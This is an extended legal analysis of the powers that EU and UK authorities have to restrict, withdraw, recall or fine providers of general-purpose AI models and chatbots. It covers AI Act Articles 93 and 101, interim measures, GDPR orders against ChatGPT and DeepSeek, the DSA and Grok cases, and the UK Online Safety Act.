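Lawmakers may have left Article 55 out of point (a) on purpose. Mitigating a systemic risk can mean retraining a model or removing functions that customers pay for, and experts often disagree about whether it is necessary. It would therefore be sensible to require an independent evaluation before the Commission intervenes, as point (b) does. If point (a) covered Article 55, the Commission could avoid that requirement by presenting a mitigation measure as a compliance measure.

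This explanation works for the duty to mitigate but not for the other duties in Article 55. For example, the Commission doesn't need an evaluation to establish that a provider hasn't reported an incident. Article 91, on information, names Articles 53 and 55 together, so the omission of Article 55 from Article 93 could be a mistake. A court might still hesitate to read Article 55 into a provision that can lead to a fine.

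The Commission can use other powers to get round this gap. It can fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55, because Article 101 covers infringements of any "relevant provisions" of the Act. It can use Article 91 to demand the facts that an incident report should have contained. It could also restrict a model's supply until the provider has reassessed it, although it would then have to justify the restriction itself. If Model X's provider never finished its reassessment, the Commission could also test the model, but point (a) would not let it simply request the missing assessment.

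### How much the Commission must prove before removing a model

The Commission can request mitigation under point (b), such as a new filter, only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but Article 93 sets no such condition for taking the model off the market. This can be read literally, since the drafters attached a condition to mitigation and could have attached the same one to withdrawal. Leaving it out also makes practical sense, because an evaluation takes time and a dangerous model might do harm in the meantime.

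A provider would answer that the harshest measure can't have the lowest threshold. "Necessary" normally means that no milder measure would work, and the EU law principle of proportionality requires much the same. A withdrawal would also affect every product built on the model. The provider would therefore argue that the Commission must first evaluate the model or have equally strong evidence from another source.

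The second half of that argument seems right. A court is unlikely to add an evaluation requirement to the Act, but it would want evidence that matched the severity of the measure. The Commission appears to expect this, because Regnier said removal was for "extreme cases". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, similarly refers to "serious cases". Neither phrase appears in the article.

The wording of point (c) doesn't require the provider to have broken the law. A provider could follow every rule and still learn that its model gives ordinary users a dangerous ability. The Commission could then request a withdrawal based on the risk alone, although the provider would probably reply that the Act regulates providers' conduct and creates no general power to ban products. At the other extreme, the Commission could in theory request the withdrawal of a small model because its provider hasn't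 published a summary of its training data. That request would be very hard to defend as proportionate while a fine or a compliance request was available.

### What it means to recall a model

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and neither definition mentions models. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aimed at returning a system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use after the provider has made it available to deployers (the organisations and people who use it under their own authority).

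The obvious solution is to apply the definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems to models as well. Article 93 uses both terms for models, so they must mean something there, and these definitions are the closest guide. They also suit hosted models fairly well, since a provider can take a model out of service by closing the interface customers use to reach it.

The counter-argument is that a company shouldn't be fined for failing to do something the law never defined. A model is also often a component, and its direct customers may be businesses that build their own systems with it. The definition of recall for AI systems doesn't specify whether recalling a model means disabling those systems too, and Article 93 gives the Commission power only over the model's provider.

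The Commission could avoid most of the dispute over what "recall" means by naming the steps it wants the provider to take, such as closing the interface to EU customers, ending licences by a certain date and removing official downloads. The phrase "aimed at" might also let the developer of an open-weight model comply by making a genuine effort, even if copies remained in use.

The phrase "restrict the making available on the market" is easier to interpret. Article 3 defines making available as supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and this definition does cover general-purpose models. A restriction of this kind therefore applies only to the EU, and the provider could continue to serve customers elsewhere.

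### Interim measures in urgent cases

The Commission gave itself a faster procedure in Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It can order interim measures by decision, including a measure to prevent a model from being made available, according to the European Commission's text. It must meet these conditions:

- It has not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.
- The case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements or another public interest covered by the Act.
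- It has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows that the provider has broken the Act.

The last condition means that danger alone isn't enough. If Model X's provider had capped hacking tasks the day after its light test, reassessed the model promptly and informed the AI Office, the Commission might struggle to find an infringement even if the model remained risky. It would have to rely on Article 93 instead. The Commission faces the same problem with models that were on the market before August 2025, until their transitional period ends.

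The regulation doesn't limit how long an interim measure can last or require the Commission to open proceedings afterwards. The Digital Services Act has a similar provision for online platforms, but it allows interim measures only for a specified period, which the Commission can extend.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed interim measures on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. He argued that failures in one model can spread quickly to the companies and people who depend on it, and cited the precautionary principle in EU law. He asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on the market and to make it available after proceedings have begun, but the final text does neither.

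The missing confirmation probably matters little, because continuing to serve customers is a form of making a model available, which an order could stop. The time restriction matters more, because it could force the Commission to choose between opening proceedings early and keeping its power to act urgently.

The language versions of Article 5(3) may also differ in meaning. In the English version, the risk of "serious damage" seems to apply to every item in the list that follows. In the German version, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, serious damage relates only to health, and "other reasons of public interest" is a separate ground. The German reading would make it easier to act over a threat to fundamental rights, for example. All language versions have equal force, so a court would have to consider the provision's purpose.

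### Does the Act allow interim measures?

The Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself new powers, only to fill in details where the Act tells it to. The regulation's preamble relies in particular on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) concerns how evaluations work and how the Commission selects experts. According to the European Commission's text, Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither clause mentions interim measures, and no recital in the regulation explains them.

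CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that the Commission should remove the power to order interim measures from the draft regulation. The technology trade association said that EU law allows such measures only against AI systems, not models, and that they could affect many downstream products and might be unworkable for open-source models. If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted it to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final regulation does not require this.

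BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called Article 92 "an evaluation power, not an intervention power" (BSA, 2026). It was objecting to the Commission's right to modify a model's state during tests, not to interim measures, but its argument applies more strongly to an order that takes the model off the market.

The wording of Article 101(6) is also a problem for the Commission. It authorises rules and procedural safeguards for proceedings about fines, but the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens such proceedings. And an order that stops a company from selling its product is hard to describe as a procedural safeguard.

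The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already gives it this power. If it may request a withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate, the regulation merely sets out how it can do so quickly and protects the provider by also requiring a prima facie infringement. Competition law offers some support. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that without them the Commission might be unable to use its final powers effectively.

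*Camera Care* is a weaker precedent today because EU lawmakers have since written interim measures expressly into the competition rules and the Digital Services Act, which makes the omission of such measures from the AI Act look more like a choice. The Court also derived the power from existing legislation and did not let the Commission create it in a regulation of its own. It required the measures to be temporary and the company to keep its essential procedural rights.

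Article 101 lists no fine specifically for disobeying an interim order. If an interim order counts as a measure requested under Article 93, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it, but must also show that the measure was necessary and appropriate. If the order rests on a separate power, the Commission must find both a legal basis and a penalty elsewhere in the Act. The Commission's position is therefore strongest if it treats an interim order as a fast use of Article 93, although a court could reasonably reject that reading. No court appears to have ruled on this.

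CCIA Europe's complaint that providers have no right to be heard seems only partly correct. Article 94 of the Act applies Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation to providers of general-purpose models. Article 18 normally gives a company at least 10 working days to comment before an authority acts against it. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. Article 5(3) describes urgency in almost the same terms as this exception, which may explain why Article 5(3) refers awkwardly to "safety requirements".

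### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

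The fixed amount makes the maximum fine a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, €15 million is 7.5% of turnover. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

The maximum fine for refusing to withdraw a model is 3% of turnover. The higher maximum given in some press reports on the AI Act, 7% of turnover or €35 million, is for prohibited practices, such as supplying systems that generate non-consensual intimate images (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A company that both develops a model and runs a banned system on it could face the higher limit, but only for the system.

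A single fine might not persuade a large company to switch off a successful model. If a provider with a turnover of €20 billion earned more than €600 million a year from the model in the EU, paying could be cheaper than complying. Regulators often solve this with periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as the company refuses. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention such payments. But Uuk pointed out that neither set the grounds, procedure or maximum amounts for them, and the Commission did not fill this gap in the final regulation. The Commission could try to fine the provider again if it kept refusing, but the provider would probably argue that it had already paid for the same conduct.

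### The provider's rights before a fine

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The minimum in the draft implementing regulation was 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had wanted four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline if it explains why it needs one, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

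The observations can't exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only supply evidence. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions for complex cases, and BSA wanted an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in competition cases. The final regulation provides neither exceptions nor hearings. The lack of a hearing could put a provider at a disadvantage in a dispute over test methods, where questions and answers may be more useful than a long written argument.

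The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see every document unredacted, provided they don't share the contents with the provider. If the provider's defence depends on a document, they can ask for a version it may read. The Commission can withhold a document from these advisers in exceptional cases, and neither they nor the provider can see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

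These rules apply to fines. Before an ordinary request to withdraw a model, the provider has the right to comment under Article 94, but the implementing regulation doesn't entitle it to preliminary findings or access to the file. A company could therefore have less time to respond before losing its EU customers than before paying a fine, even if the withdrawal cost it far more.

### Time limits, reopened cases and the courts

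The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continued or was repeated, from the day it ended. Each request for information, request for access to a model, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the period, but restarts normally can't extend it beyond ten years. If Model X's provider left a risk unmitigated until 13 August 2027, the Commission would have until August 2032 to fine the provider, or until August 2037 at most if it kept restarting the period. Any time the EU courts spend reviewing a decision is added to these limits. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can restart too.

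If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision, but it can reopen them. The regulation gives several examples of reasons to do so:

- Measures that the Commission requested have proved ineffective.
- The provider has broken its binding commitments.
- The decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The systemic risks of the model at EU level have changed significantly.

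The last reason matters most for a model that turns out to be more capable than expected, because it doesn't require the provider to have misled the Commission. A new agent tool could be enough to justify reopening a case. A rule that made closure final would suit AI models badly, since their risks can change while their weights stay the same. CCIA Europe criticised the draft for leaving providers in permanent legal uncertainty and wanted the Commission to reopen a case only if it discovered significant new evidence. Even after reopening a case, the Commission would have to prove an infringement before imposing a fine.

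A provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 grants this power only for fines. If the provider challenges a binding request to withdraw its model, the courts can annul the request but not change its terms. They also tend to give the Commission some leeway on complex technical assessments.

Under the EU treaties, the provider has two months to bring such a challenge, which doesn't suspend the measure. The provider would have to ask the court for a suspension and show that the case was urgent. For a company that had to switch off its model, the quick ruling on suspension could matter more than the final judgment, which might come years later, when the model was obsolete.

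### Model X on the ordinary and the urgent route

Suppose again that the AI Office receives Model X's updated report on 20 August 2027 and doubts that the new filter works. The dates below are assumptions, apart from the minimum periods for comments and observations.

| Date | Step on the ordinary route |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2027 | After consulting the AI Board, the Commission demands access for an evaluation |
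| 15 October | Testers report that a simple trick defeats the filter, which raises serious and substantiated concern |
| 18 October to 5 November | Structured dialogue, in which the provider offers only a better filter at some later date |
| 8 to 24 November | The provider comments on a planned restriction, with at least 10 working days to do so |
| 29 November | The Commission requests that the provider limit Model X to vetted security firms in the EU |
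| 10 December | Deadline for the restriction |
| 13 December | The provider has refused, and the Commission opens proceedings for a fine |
| 10 January 2028 | Preliminary findings |
| 31 January 2028 | Earliest possible deadline for the provider's observations |

The restriction would take effect 112 days after the AI Office received the report, if the provider obeyed. If the provider refused, Model X could stay online while the Commission prepared a fine. The Commission could act faster by skipping the structured dialogue, or by ordering the restriction without an evaluation if it had other strong evidence.

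Suppose the Commission learns on 23 August that criminals have used Model X to break into several hospitals, and that the provider had left the model unrestricted for six weeks after its own test showed the danger. These facts support a prima facie finding that the provider failed to mitigate a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires, and the threat to patients makes the case urgent. Under the urgent route, the Commission could within days order the provider to stop supplying Model X in the EU, then hear its objections and review the order.

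The provider would probably ask the EU courts to suspend the order and argue that Article 5(3) has no basis in the Act. The Commission could reduce that risk by also making an urgent request under Article 93, which doesn't require a dialogue or an evaluation before a withdrawal. The provider would then have to defeat both measures to keep Model X available without risking a fine. The Commission should do all this before it opens proceedings about the same conduct, because it couldn't order interim measures afterwards.

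### Has the Commission used these powers?

There is no public sign that the Commission had requested a measure under Article 93, ordered an interim measure or fined a model provider by early December 2026. Even with OpenAI and Anthropic, it had gone no further than requesting information by 4 December, according to the spokesperson quoted by Bloomberg. An informal dialogue could have produced changes that neither side announced.

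According to Uuk, the open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain also called for the Commission to use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Regnier's remarks in September show that the Commission is willing to mention recalls in public. If it opens the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will no longer be able to order interim measures under Article 5(3) over the conduct in those cases, so it would have to use Article 93 to impose any restriction.

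## Other European powers that can take an AI service offline

Most people use a model through a chatbot or another service, so an authority can cut off much of its use without an order against the model. Three EU laws allow this: the AI Act's rules on systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Italy has used the GDPR against several chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

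### Who supervises a chatbot under the AI Act

The AI Office normally supervises both a chatbot and the model behind it if the same company makes them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to make the Office "exclusively competent" for such systems, including those whose model comes from another company in the same group. The Office is also the sole supervisor of any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

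ChatGPT falls under the AI Office on both grounds. If a bank builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the chatbot. National authorities also supervise some systems built by the model's own provider, such as those used in critical infrastructure or the courts.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act has to ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is a long time if the danger is urgent, but the Office can also act on its own initiative. Before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authorities of the affected countries, but it doesn't need their consent.

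The AI Office has some stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model it runs on. It can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment, which Article 101 doesn't clearly allow for models. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, on the most sensible reading of the clumsy wording. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would pay up to about €2.7 million a day. After a little over seven months, the total would exceed €600 million, the most the Commission could fine the same company for refusing to withdraw a model.

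The Office also has the enforcement powers in Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. One of these lets it require other online companies to restrict access to a website when the website's owner has ignored an order and nothing else would remove a serious risk. Article 93 gives the Commission no comparable power over third parties.

### How an authority can have a system withdrawn or recalled

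The European Commission's *Article 79* page describes the procedure for AI systems that present a risk. An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to believe that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict the system or take it off the national market.

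Other countries can object to such a national measure. The deadlines in the table come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Step | Most infringements | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Other authorities or the Commission object to the national measure | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
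| The Commission decides whether a disputed measure is justified | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

If the Commission upholds a disputed measure, every member state has to restrict the system too. One country can therefore start a process that removes a system from the whole EU market.

The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall apply directly to systems, so there is less room to argue about what an order to withdraw or recall one means. But the order covers only that system, not other companies' products built on the same model.

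Greater capability alone doesn't justify an order under Article 79. Suppose the provider of Model X, the hypothetical hosted model, runs a chatbot on it. A jump in hacking skill could justify an evaluation, because attacks on hospitals endanger health. But before issuing an order, the authority would have to find that the chatbot broke a rule for AI systems. Few of these rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. They are mainly the prohibitions in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, and neither article bans a system for being good at hacking. The duty to mitigate Model X's systemic risk applies to the model rather than the chatbot, and only the Commission can enforce it.

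Article 82 allows action against a system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. However, the text on the European Commission's *Article 82* page covers only high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose, such as selecting job applicants, and usually excludes general chatbots. The rules that define the category don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 82 is of little use before then.

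### When a failed safeguard makes a chatbot illegal

The new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is more relevant to a misjudged release. It covers systems intended to generate such material, as well as general systems if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

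According to recital 12 of the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must account for foreseeable ways to bypass them and correct misuse that it observes or others report. An image generator could therefore be legal at release and become illegal months later if users found a simple way past its filters and the provider didn't block it.

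The recital states that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the ability to make the images, so a case would depend on the safeguards. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable for an open-source release depends partly on how it is distributed. A provider that can't change copies already downloaded might therefore have to do less than one that hosts its system.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

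Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot has to process its users' accounts and messages, so such a ban can amount to an order to shut it down.

The Italian authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into ChatGPT after press reports about technical faults on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI hadn't properly informed people about the use of their data and had no apparent legal basis for training on it. It also criticised inaccurate answers about people and the lack of an age check.

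OpenAI blocked Italian users in response and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks later. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had by then made its privacy policy more visible and given people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training. These changes addressed the authority's privacy complaints but did not change the model's capabilities.

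The inquiry continued after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training on personal data without an adequate legal basis (Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024)). It also ordered a public awareness campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

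The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, citing the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction. That point probably concerned OpenAI's move to Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI set up its establishment in Dublin in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

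The judgment annulled the fine, not the 2023 order, which had ended long before. OpenAI's Irish establishment would make a similar order harder today, because the Garante would normally have to leave the case to the Irish authority. Article 66 of the GDPR still lets the Garante act alone in exceptional, urgent cases, but only within Italy and for at most three months, which would be long enough to repeat the four-week block of 2023.

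### Italy's order against DeepSeek in 2025

The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. It asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, where they stored it and on what legal basis. They answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

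The order had no fixed end date. There appears to be no public record of DeepSeek agreeing to changes as OpenAI did, of the Garante lifting the order, or of a court ruling on it.

DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, and the order didn't cover copies that others ran. An Italian company could download the weights and run them on its own servers without sending anything to China. The company would then be responsible for its own use of personal data.

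In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. It accepted that an authority might order the developer to erase such a model, if that was proportionate. Authorities could act only on problems that concern personal data. They would have no grounds to act just because Model X became better at hacking, but they might if it began to reveal private details from its training data.

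The Garante can also take much milder steps. Its annual report describes a formal warning about deepfakes, addressed to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff rather than the companies that run them (Garante, 2026).

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. The Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can search the web for its answers (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

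OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties under the DSA. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content, harm to minors and threats to elections or public security. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

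It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) attaches the new duties to that function. OpenAI could argue that the duties don't cover conversations that never trigger a web search, which may include requests to write code. The Commission could answer that it designated ChatGPT as a whole, and that users see one product with one text box.

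The DSA can require a company to reassess the risks of its service after release, at least once a year and before adding a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A much stronger model behind ChatGPT's search could be such a function. But the DSA sets no specific deadline for reassessment if someone discovers a new ability in the model already running, so the company might not reassess until the next yearly assessment.

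The Commission normally has to find that the company broke the DSA, for example by failing to mitigate a risk, before it can force a change. In urgent cases it can order interim measures during its proceedings if users face serious damage and there is a prima facie infringement. Greater capability alone would not meet either test.

The Commission can ask the regulator in a company's home country to seek a court order restricting access to the company's service. It can do this only if all other powers have failed and the infringement continues to cause serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The court can restrict access for four weeks at a time. For OpenAI and X, the request would go to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

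### The Commission's case on Grok and X

On 31 December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. X didn't restrict the function until 8 January.

The Commission opened a formal DSA investigation into X later that month (Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened a separate investigation). It is examining whether X assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It is also examining whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report first (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The case therefore concerns how X handled the release more than what Grok's model can do.

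Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission accepted the omission, other platforms could avoid assessing a chatbot by treating it as a separate product.

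The case was still undecided in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks. A decision on Grok could force X to change or remove the chatbot on its platform, but the DSA's rules for X might not cover Grok's separate app or the model that xAI sells to other companies.

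Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban on such tools when it could have enforced existing law vigorously. The slow pace of the Grok case supports her criticism, but the ban now lets the AI Office act against Grok's weak safeguards without showing that X mismanaged a risk to its whole platform. It also lets the Office act against the separate app. The Office can't use the ban to punish X or xAI for what happened in January, before the ban applied.

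The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act, but under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the authorities may use what they learn under the DSA to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit of ChatGPT revealed that its model had a dangerous new ability and OpenAI refused consent, the AI Office would probably have to obtain the same facts again through a request under Article 91 of the AI Act before it could use them in a case about the model.

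## How the UK Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots, and how Ofcom can have a service cut off

UK law has no counterpart to Article 93 of the EU AI Act, so no British regulator has a specific power to order a general-purpose model off the market. The closest law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine the company behind an online service and ask a court to cut the service off. Parliament wrote the Act with social media and search engines in mind, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on features largely unrelated to how dangerous the underlying model is.

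### Which chatbots the Act covers

The *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. It defines a user-to-user service as one where content that a user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* describes search services as those that let people search more than one website.

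Neither definition mentions AI, but Ofcom explained how they apply to chatbots in an open letter in November 2024. It published the letter after users of one platform had built "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers whose deaths had become national news. The table sorts common kinds of chatbot according to Ofcom's interpretation of the definitions.

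| Kind of chatbot | Does the Act cover it? | What the duties concern |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web to answer | Yes, as a search service | What users find in or through its search results |
| Lets users share outputs, or publish bots they have made | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Shared outputs, and what the user-made bots produce for others |
| Sits inside a social network | Yes, as part of the network | AI-generated posts, on the same terms as posts written by people |
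| Talks to one user at a time, using only its model | No, unless it can generate pornography | At most, age checks |

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot produces. Ofcom has said that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). The same reasoning would seem to apply to text. A provider might therefore have duties over bomb-making instructions that its chatbot finds on a website, but not over the same instructions if the chatbot generates them from what it learned in training.

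The last row of the table covers many products. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concludes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act. Two ministers acknowledged the problem in March 2026 in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), which described the Act as having "an uneven application to generative AI services". Two chatbots that run on identical weights can have different legal duties because only one has a share button.

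The Online Safety Act's rules on pornography cover some one-to-one chatbots that would otherwise fall outside the Act. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind the companion chatbot service Joi.com. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site for lacking robust age checks, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). Age checks keep children off a service but don't change what the model can do for adults.

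### What changed in 2026

The gap became a political problem in January, when Grok's sexualised images of women and children spread on X. Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's "nudification tool", according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026). In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Ziady's *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the technology moves on so quickly that the legislation struggles to keep up".

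The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, didn't impose those duties directly. It added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, according to the official list of amendments, *Changes to Legislation Results*. The new section lets the Secretary of State make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to more AI services.

According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers took this two-step approach because they were still consulting and gathering evidence on which measures work. They couldn't yet write the duties into the bill, and they didn't want to wait for another one. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect.

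The text that ministers tabled in March for the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* gives them broad discretion over AI services. It defines an "AI service" as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of it does so. Ministers can make regulations that give providers the same duties on illegal content as a social network or a search engine, or similar ones, and give Ofcom the matching powers to demand information and impose fines. They can also exempt particular kinds of service. But they can use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which are crimes listed in the Online Safety Act, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud.

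In June, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) described the new Act as only laying the groundwork for regulating chatbots. There is no sign that ministers had made the regulations by November, so the Online Safety Act still imposes no duties on a one-to-one chatbot that doesn't search the web or produce pornography.

A second law of 29 April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular online services or features. The government has announced that under-18s will get regular breaks from chatbots. In November it was still considering further options, including a ban on chatbots that pose a serious threat to children, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026). None of these measures would restrict what an adult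 can do with a chatbot.

Lawyers' accounts conflict on whether supplying an unsafe chatbot is now a crime. The House of Lords voted for such an offence on 18 March. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), RPC expected the government to oppose it in the Commons because ministers preferred to extend the regulatory regime. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content as part of the final Act. Osborne Clarke's more detailed summary omits that offence and describes narrower ones of making, possessing or supplying image generators designed for child sexual abuse material or for fake intimate images of real people. Given the expected opposition, Clyde & Co may be describing the Lords' version or those narrower offences.

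### When a provider must reassess its service

The provider of a regulated service must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content on it. Providers of user-to-user services must also assess the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences. If children are likely to use a service, its provider must separately assess the risks to them.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the provider to take appropriate steps to keep these assessments up to date, and to carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to the design or operation of the service. The second duty is stricter about timing than most of the EU's rules for models, since the provider can't launch the change first and assess it afterwards.

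The Act doesn't define "significant", so it's uncertain whether replacing the model behind a chatbot counts as a significant change. The model determines most of what a chatbot produces, so it would be strange not to treat it as part of the design. According to Mondaq, Ofcom is examining whether X failed to assess the risk of illegal content before introducing or modifying Grok, so it evidently thinks a change to an AI feature can trigger the duty. In October 2026 it also opened a case against Meta over whether the company had adequately assessed the risks of Instants, a new Instagram feature, before launching it.

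A provider would reply that developers update their models every few weeks, so "significant" must exclude some updates. It could add that the assessment concerns illegal content and crime. Replacing a model with one that is better at mathematics is a large technical change, but it hardly alters those risks.

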